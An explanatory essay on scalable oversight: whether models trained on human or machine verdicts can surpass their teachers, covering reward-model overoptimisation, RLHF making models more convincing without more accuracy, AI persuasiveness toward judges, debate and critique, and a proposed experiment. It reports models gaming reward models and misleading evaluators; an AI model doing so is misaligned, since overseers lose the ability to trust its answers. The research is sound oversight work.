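A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), points to a similar effect in a newer model, Llama-3-8b. The researchers told the model whether a particular feature was positive, negative or unknown, and recorded what it claimed about the feature. After training on human feedback, the model made more overly positive claims, and the increase was largest when the truth was unknown to it. The study measured what the model claimed, not whether people believed it.

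### Overoptimisation

Training against a reward model creates a further problem, because the reward model only approximates the judgement of the people whose verdicts it learned from. The learner's score can keep rising while the quality of its outputs stalls or falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a machine judge in place of people. A large "gold" model scored pairs of outputs and always labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised outputs against them, and checked the results with the gold model.

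They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the learner writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved from the learner's original behaviour, using a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

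- best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. It returns to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

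Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger learner gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the learner for moving away from that point worked no better than stopping early.

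Random errors in the scores explain part of this. The highest-scoring outputs tend to be those whose scores happen to be too high. If true quality and random error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an output that scores 4 points above average has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. But a higher score still means higher expected quality, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else, such as a different pattern of errors, must explain why quality eventually falls.

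The gold model both supplied the comparisons and set the standard of quality, so the curve shows how far a learner can drift from its *teacher's* preferences. A developer can detect that drift by asking the teacher to judge the new outputs, but asking will not expose the teacher's own mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people approved of the trained model more often than before, so a developer could not have told from their approval that its accuracy had barely improved.

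*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

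√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is too small, the learner cannot use everything in the data. If it is too large, the learner risks overoptimisation. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs. If output quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2,000 outputs is on average at most 3.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 2 million is at most 5.4 better. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

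Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter machine judge. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They also prove that the same relationship holds when the comparisons contain a common kind of random error. But they define quality by the preferences of the judge that supplies the comparisons, so more comparisons bring the learner closer to those preferences, whether or not the judge is right.

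### Teachers change their standards

So far, we have assumed that the teacher always responds to a given output in the same way. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that real people's responses depend on how the learner has been behaving.

Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain squares. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (strong punishment) to +50 (strong praise). The researchers had programmed all the dog's movements. In the first two attempts, depending on the group, the dog crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third attempt, it took the safe but slow route for every group.

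People rewarded the dog for improving rather than for the action itself. Participants who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares gave the first step of the third attempt an average of +9.8. Those who had seen the slow route gave the same step −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

A teacher who becomes more demanding as the learner improves may approve fewer wrong outputs, which would counteract the rise in false positives. Changing standards also make approval rates harder to compare, because a learner can improve without being approved more often. Old verdicts may also become outdated. The bowling program in Warnell and colleagues' experiment kept training on stored feedback, so it may have trained on both praise for early improvement and later criticism based on a higher standard.

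MacGlashan and colleagues argue that learning methods should take advantage of the way a teacher's feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. Their method treats feedback as a sign of how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does. A teacher can then correctly praise a mediocre action while the learner is bad and criticise the same action once the learner is good.

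### How easily can a model persuade its judge?

A learner that explains its answers can influence a verdict through the explanation as well as the answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current models are when asked to persuade. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with models or human persuaders.

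In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted attitudes by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After being coached with the help of the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in the fourth experiment they were more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

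The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The most worrying result for a teacher is that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. A teacher who reads a long explanation without checking it might be just as easy to mislead.

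But these people were forming opinions about policies, not deciding whether an answer was correct, and nobody paid them to find mistakes. The models were also following instructions to persuade, so the study does not show that training on verdicts would make a learner more persuasive. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for training, because training uses the verdict a teacher gives straight after reading the output.

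Limiting the length of explanations might reduce the learner's influence, since doing so removed the models' advantage here. But a shorter explanation can leave out details a teacher needs to check the answer.

### Critiques and debate

A second model can also help the teacher. In *critique*, it points out possible mistakes in the learner's output before the teacher gives a verdict. Suppose training has raised the example teacher's false positive rate to 60%. If the critic prevents half of those false approvals and a tenth of the correct ones, the false positive rate falls to 30% and the true positive rate to 81%, so J rises from 0.3 to 0.51. But if the critic's false alarms are as convincing as its real discoveries, it also prevents half of the correct approvals. The true positive rate then falls to 45%, and J to 0.15.

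A critic therefore needs to be more convincing when it is right than when it is wrong. Training it on the teacher's approval does not guarantee this, because the critic could learn to raise plausible objections to good work.

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and the teacher decides between them. The hope is that the model defending the right answer can expose the other's mistakes. Debate might also reduce the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because both sides can supply equally large amounts of information. Their experiments did not test this, since each person heard from only one persuader.

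Wen and colleagues cite studies that reach conflicting conclusions about debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports a failure, while *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) report successes. Wen and colleagues add that most work on helping human judges does not test whether the help works against subtle, misleading mistakes. They give one exception, a 2022 study of AI-written critiques. A critic that finds ordinary mistakes may be much less useful once training has left only the mistakes that are hard to see.

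### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single person can judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes dividing the work among specialists. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say confidently that it is not heart disease.

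Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to a different specialist. For each question, the researchers ask one specialist, chosen at random, whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option, as in the labelling scheme that Ishida and colleagues studied in 2017.

Even if every specialist says "no", their answers are enough to estimate the learner's accuracy. A right answer never matches the excluded option, while a wrong one matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the learner avoids the excluded option, its estimated accuracy is

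(K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

With four options, for example, a learner that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The 10% of its answers that match the excluded option are a third of its mistakes, so it is wrong an estimated 30% of the time.

The estimate is correct on average but less precise than one based on the same number of full answers. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the learner's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 12.4 times with ten.

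The method also assumes that specialists never reject the right answer. If they rejected it 10% of the time when asked about it, the estimate for this learner would fall from 70% to about 64%. Asking more questions would not reduce this error.

The specialists do not need to see the learner's answer or its reasoning. They judge an option chosen at random, so the learner cannot persuade them, and their error rates should not change as it improves. But the method needs a fixed list of options that divide neatly between specialities, so it would be hard to apply to an essay or a large computer program.

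Yin and colleagues also used the estimate for training. An automated search tried different designs for an AI system and chose among them by estimated accuracy, and they report that this improved performance. This is closer to selection than to the usual training loop, because the verdicts decided which design to keep rather than which answers to reinforce.

### Teaching the teacher

It may also be possible to make the teacher a better judge. Cha (2025), in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, tested this with 127 doctors, none of them a radiologist. Sixty-two sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and the other 65 distinguished pneumonia from oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

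In each of four rounds, the doctors studied seven X-rays for 12 seconds each and then labelled 30 others, which were used to train a small neural network. About half the doctors saw the correct diagnosis with each of the seven X-rays, and the rest saw only the images.

The table gives the difference after the fourth round between doctors who saw the diagnoses and those who did not. It uses Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

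| X-ray task | Effect on doctors' accuracy (95% interval) | Effect on network's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.27) | 0.55 (0.11 to 0.98) |
| Pneumonia or oedema | 1.01 (0.58 to 1.54) | 1.02 (0.59 to 1.55) |

The groups had been about equally accurate at the start, so a few minutes of study had improved both the doctors' labels and the networks trained on them. When Cha repeated the experiment with neural networks in place of the doctors, these simulated labellers also learned from the examples, but the networks trained on their labels did not improve meaningfully.

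The examples shown to the doctors came from the model's training images and carried the correct diagnoses, not the model's own predictions, although Cha describes them as knowledge passing from the model to the doctors. The experiment therefore shows that a few correct examples can make people better teachers. It did not test whether a learner's own answers, which may be wrong, can do the same, and those answers could also teach people the learner's mistakes. The evaluation used only 20 X-rays for each task, and the doctors supplied labels rather than verdicts.

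### Has the learner passed the person or the pair?

Giving the teacher help makes it harder to say whether a learner has outperformed its teacher. Suppose the example teacher answers 60% of questions correctly alone and 75% with an AI assistant, and a learner trained on the pair's verdicts reaches 70%. The learner has outperformed the teacher's unaided answers, which are the lowest of the three standards, but not the answers the teacher gives with the assistant.

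When an assistant helps the teacher judge, a learner that outperforms the teacher may be only weak evidence about the value of human verdicts. If the assistant could answer 80% of the questions alone, the learner might have picked up the assistant's knowledge through the teacher's approvals. The same problem arises when the assistant is a copy of the learner, because the learner may be getting back knowledge it already had.

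If each specialist can only rule out one option, it is fair to compare the learner with the whole panel, because a single specialist might answer very few questions alone and would be unimpressive to outperform. Cha's doctors should be judged by their accuracy after studying the examples, because a learner that beat only their first-round accuracy might still be worse than the doctors who had just taught it.

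The person and the assistant together are the better standard for judging whether a learner has surpassed the source of its verdicts, since both contributed to them. The person's unaided accuracy matters for the more practical question of whether someone working without the assistant should overrule the learner when they disagree.

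## How to test whether a learner has passed its teacher

If the same teacher judges the learner's answers in training and in the final test, a higher score shows that the teacher approves of more answers, but accuracy may have risen or fallen. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, approval rose while accuracy barely changed. A learner that has picked up its teacher's systematic errors can win more approval than one that is never wrong.

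Grading a learner against the teacher's answers is also circular, but it hides the learner's success rather than its failure. The teacher scores 100% by definition, so no learner can score higher. Suppose the teacher is right on 60 of 100 questions, a learner is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 54 questions and both are wrong on 4, so the learner scores at most 58%.

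### Where the correct answers can come from

A measured outcome, such as a biopsy result or an election, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but luck affects it. A doctor who rightly puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 10% will look wrong one time in ten, so a fair comparison needs many cases. People also tend to measure outcomes only where someone saw a reason to. Hekler and colleagues had biopsy results only for moles that worried a doctor, so their results don't show how the networks or the dermatologists would do on moles that doctors dismiss.

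Formal checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a number with a stored answer, are fast and easy to repeat, but they can test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the stored one. With a checker at the low end, a learner's score could change by many points if it wrote fractions differently. Tests for programs often have the opposite problem and accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of the software-repair tasks in one sample, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Proof checkers depend on someone having stated the problem correctly. An audit of five collections of formal problems found 4,833 possible faults, including empty and unprovable statements, and 398 of these faults were mechanically proven.

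A panel of experts can judge essays, diagnoses and other work that no program can check, and experts given a day should avoid many of the mistakes they would make in a minute. But the extra time may not remove mistakes that the experts share, and the dermatologists in Hekler and colleagues' study seem to have shared some. Panels of language models have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. A panel also can't show that a learner is better than the panel, because every disagreement is counted as the learner's mistake.

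Experimenters can also ask questions whose answers they know and the teacher doesn't. They can create some of these by starting from the answer, such as multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. But the learner may have already seen the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. It reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated calculations. On these, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, made only small, unstable gains with random ones, and collapsed when the rewards were reversed.

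New questions with hidden answers are usually the best way to test whether a learner is limited to its teacher's level, because the experimenters only have to know more than the teacher. The test still works with some random errors in the answer key. If 5% of the answers to a set of yes/no questions are wrong at random, a true difference of 5 points between two learners shrinks to 4.5. Errors that match the teacher's misconceptions distort the results much more, because a learner loses points for correctly answering questions the teacher would get wrong.

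### Certification without ground truth

For cases where nobody has the right answers, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose comparing an upper bound on people's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's. They calculate both bounds from how often labels agree.

Two annotators who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability p and their successes are unrelated, both are right p² of the time, so they agree at least that often. The method assumes that annotators' successes are either unrelated or tend to fall on the same items, which would make them agree more often still. In either case, p can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate:

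U = √(average agreement between pairs of annotators)

The lower bound on the model's accuracy is how often it matches the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote:

L = share of items on which the model matches the majority

When the model matches the majority, it is right unless the majority is wrong, in which case the shared mistake inflates L. L still can't exceed the model's true accuracy if, on the items the majority gets wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. When both assumptions hold and L is greater than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

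Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labeled each of the 10,000 pairs in the test set. Two annotators agreed about 77.3% of the time, so U = √0.773 = 0.879. A language model called SemBERT matched the majority label on 91.9% of the pairs, so L = 0.919 and the margin is 0.04.

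This margin could be due to chance, so Xu and colleagues add half of it, 0.02, to the agreement rate. This raises the upper bound to √(0.773 + 0.02) = 0.890, leaving an allowance of 0.029 for error in L. For N items, the probability of a chance error larger than an allowance t is at most exp(−2Nt²). With N = 10,000, this is about 0.0003 for the agreement rate (t = 0.02) and almost zero for L (t = 0.029), so the confidence that the model beats the average annotator is 99.97%.

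This figure leaves out the comparison of each annotator with themselves, which always gives 100% agreement. The theorem includes those comparisons, which raise U to 0.904. Leaving them out is safe if the annotators are equally accurate, but it can make the bound slightly too low if they aren't. With U = 0.904, the same formulas give a confidence of about 70% at best. Neither percentage accounts for the risk that the assumptions are false.

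### How shared mistakes break the certificate

Suppose five annotators answer yes/no questions. On 70% of the questions, each is right 98% of the time. On the other 30%, a common misconception makes each of them right only 30% of the time. Apart from the misconception, their mistakes are independent. Their average accuracy is 77.6%, and any two of them agree on average on 84.7% of the questions, which gives U = 0.920.

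A learner that has fully picked up the misconception is right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy is 70%. But because it matches the majority on 95.1% of the questions, the method certifies it as better than the average annotator, when it is 7.6 points worse.

The upper bound is still correct in this example, because shared mistakes only increase agreement, which loosens the bound. The lower bound fails because the learner repeats almost every mistake the majority makes. A learner trained on the annotators' own verdicts is especially likely to do this, so the method is least reliable for the learners it would be used to test here.

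Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on images of coloured shapes. Annotators had to name the most common colour or shape, and a computer could supply the correct answer. Both assumptions held. When the human majority named the wrong shape, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. However, these models had been trained on other generated images, apparently with correct labels, so they had no chance to learn the annotators' mistakes.

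They recommend collecting some ground truth to check the assumptions. Only items that the majority gets wrong are informative for the lower bound. If the majority is wrong 10% of the time, checking 300 items would yield about 30 such items.

### Measuring the teacher

A decisive experiment needs a task on which people make both random and consistent mistakes. Probability puzzles would work well, because people share some wrong intuitions about them, a computer can calculate the answers, and experimenters can generate new puzzles. The learner should be a small language model that starts out less accurate than its teacher, so that it has to improve to pass the teacher. In the figures below, the teacher answers 60% of the puzzles correctly and the learner starts at 50%.

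Each teacher first answers every puzzle unaided and, at least a week later, judges proposed answers to the same puzzles. The delay matters because someone who has just worked out an answer may simply compare the proposal with it. The experimenters could reverse the order for half the puzzles to see whether order matters.

Having the teacher judge the same outputs twice separates random mistakes from consistent ones. Suppose a teacher judges 500 wrong outputs and approves 100 of them. When the teacher judges the same outputs again, reworded and mixed with others, about 20 of those 100 will be approved again if the mistakes are random, and all 100 if they are consistent. A count of 60 would fit a teacher who always approves about 11% of wrong outputs and has a 10% chance of approving each of the rest.

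The experiment also requires an estimate of J for each puzzle, and single verdicts are too noisy to provide one. If the teacher accepts right answers to a puzzle at the usual rate of 90% and wrong answers at the usual rate of 20%, an estimate from one verdict on a right answer and one on a wrong answer will not be positive 28% of the time. With five verdicts on each, this falls to about 1%.

However, averaging J over all the wrong answers to a puzzle can be misleading. Suppose the teacher approves the right answer 80% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 90% of the time and three others 10% of the time each. If the learner gives the four wrong answers equally often, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but continued training favours the tempting wrong answer. So a puzzle should count as having positive J only if the teacher approves the right answer more often than every common wrong one.

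Testers have to repeat these measurements at the end of training, on the learner's final answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a machine judge that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### The learners to compare

The experimenters train four copies of the same model:

- One learns from the teacher's verdicts on its answers.
- One learns to reproduce the teacher's own answers.
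- One retrains on its own answers, with no verdicts.
- One learns from shuffled verdicts, which have no connection with whether its answers are right.

Comparing verdicts with the teacher's own answers shows whether people's being able to recognise a right answer adds anything to their being able to produce one. The copy that retrains on its own answers shows how much of the improvement comes from practice alone. A tougher version would reward that copy for giving its most common answer. Gupta and Joshi report that, without any teacher, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%.

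The experimenters shuffle the verdicts by keeping the number of approvals for each puzzle and assigning those approvals to the learner's answers at random. The update rule and the approval rate stay the same, but J is zero.

An easier alternative is to train two copies of the learner and give the second copy the rewards that the first one earned, whatever the second answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used this design with eight pairs of models. The models whose rewards depended on their own answers settled on one answer, giving it in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes. Their twins gave that answer in only 634, so they learned much less from the same rewards when those rewards did not depend on their answers.

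Shuffled verdicts are an essential control because some models improve a great deal without any information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to a partly trained version of the language model OLMo-2. They replaced the mathematics questions with random text and kept only the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. The model started at 20.5% on separate arithmetic problems, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23% at any point. The training contained no questions or information about right answers, so the improvement must have come from ability the model already had.

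These gains came on newly generated problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain them, and the control is still needed even when the questions are new. Researchers also can't assume how a model will respond. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings, including experiments in which random rewards made models worse. Mao and colleagues also found that two versions of OLMo, both starting at 3.5% accuracy, reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards. Equal starting accuracy therefore isn't enough, and all four learners must start from exactly the same version of the model.

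Training should continue until accuracy levels off, with a stopping rule fixed in advance and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Otherwise, slow progress or the penalty could be mistaken for a limit set by the teacher. The main result should be the learner's final accuracy rather than its best accuracy during training, since a developer who relied on verdicts couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked.

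### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the teacher's measured J is positive on 85% of the puzzles. The table covers puzzles that the teacher has judged and that the learner sometimes answers correctly.

| | Ceiling at the teacher's answer accuracy | Ceiling set by the share of puzzles with positive J | Prior knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real verdicts | Levels off at 60% or below | Rises to about 85% and stops | Same gain as shuffled verdicts |
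| Teacher's own answers | Levels off at 60% or below | Usually ends below real verdicts | About the same gain as shuffled verdicts |
| Own unjudged outputs | Stays near 50% | Stays near 50% | About the same gain as real verdicts |
| Shuffled verdicts | Stays near 50% | Stays near 50% | Same gain as real verdicts |
| Result that would refute it | Real verdicts take the learner above 60% while both controls stay below | The learner ends up right on clearly more than 85% | Real verdicts clearly beat both controls |

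The controls are learners trained on shuffled verdicts and learners trained on their own unjudged outputs. If they also exceed 60%, the learner had a source of knowledge other than the verdicts, and the result is little evidence of whether verdicts limit a learner's performance.

A learner that is right on more than 85% of the puzzles must be right on some where the teacher prefers a wrong answer. It would probably have learned a general rule from the other puzzles, and the experimenters could confirm this by testing it on puzzles the teacher never judged. If accuracy levels off at, say, 70%, the ceiling at 85% might still exist, but something else stopped the learner first. The learner may have found a new kind of wrong answer that the teacher approves, which should show up in the second measurement of J.

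If the learner beats a copy trained on shuffled verdicts, that shows only that its prior knowledge didn't do everything. The real verdicts may still have just identified a task it could already do, as Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest for some language tasks. Training more copies on different numbers of verdicts would help to test this. If a copy trained on 100 verdicts does almost as well as one trained on 10,000, the verdicts probably did little more than identify the task. Steady improvement over thousands of verdicts would suggest that the learner kept learning from them.

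The information in the verdicts may account for only part of a learner's improvement. If the learner's score rises from 50% to 70% with shuffled verdicts and to 85% with real ones, that information accounts for 15 of the 35 points gained.

### How many puzzles and how many teachers

The number of test puzzles depends mainly on the smallest difference that matters. If two learners have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and answer separate sets of puzzles, each set needs about

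n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Telling 85% from 60% takes only about 46 puzzles per learner, so a lead that large over the teacher is easy to detect. The comparison with the controls may be much harder, because telling 85% from 80% takes about 900 puzzles per learner.

Giving both learners the same puzzles can reduce the number needed, because puzzles that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If exactly one learner is right on 15% of the puzzles (the better learner on 10% and the other on 5%), about 470 puzzles are enough. If their successes were unrelated, exactly one would be right on 29%, and using the same puzzles wouldn't reduce the number needed.

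These numbers account for chance in the choice of puzzles but not in training. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, 16 runs started from the same model and used the same stored answers. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80%. A single lucky run with shuffled verdicts could therefore hide the benefit of real ones, so each comparison needs several runs of each kind.

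The test's main requirement is the teacher's time. With 500 puzzles, judging three answers to each puzzle five times takes 7,500 verdicts. Training one learner on four answers per puzzle for five rounds takes another 10,000. At 30 seconds per verdict, one teacher would spend nearly 150 hours, before repeating the training or the measurements. A claim about people in general would need at least several teachers, each compared with the learner they trained, as in the bowling experiment. The time required is probably one reason so many experiments use machine judges.

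### Why record benchmark scores don't settle the question

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic claims new records on several outside benchmarks. On problems like these, such models are almost certainly more accurate than most of the people whose verdicts helped to train them, but the scores don't show that the verdicts are the reason.

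OpenAI credits Astra to its combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming often uses automatic checks, which can reward a correct answer that no human judge would have recognised. A model could therefore reach a record score in mathematics even if human verdicts added nothing to its mathematical ability.

Public documents don't give enough detail to separate these influences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a template under the EU's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The sources include conversations with users, examples of professional work and material generated by earlier models, but the summary gives no figures for human verdicts or automatic checks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for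 Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning and feedback from users, but it doesn't give amounts either. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries, found vague and incomplete information.

Even knowing the exact amounts would not settle the question. Astra trained partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so people's verdicts on those models may have influenced it indirectly. A small number of verdicts could also have a large effect if they trained the model to use particular abilities it already had.

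Human verdicts probably matter most for work such as essays and advice, where automatic checks are hard to write. But benchmarks for such work often rely on people or other models to judge the answers, so they again risk measuring approval instead of accuracy. A developer could measure how much verdicts contribute by training otherwise identical models with and without them and comparing their results on tasks with independent ground truth.
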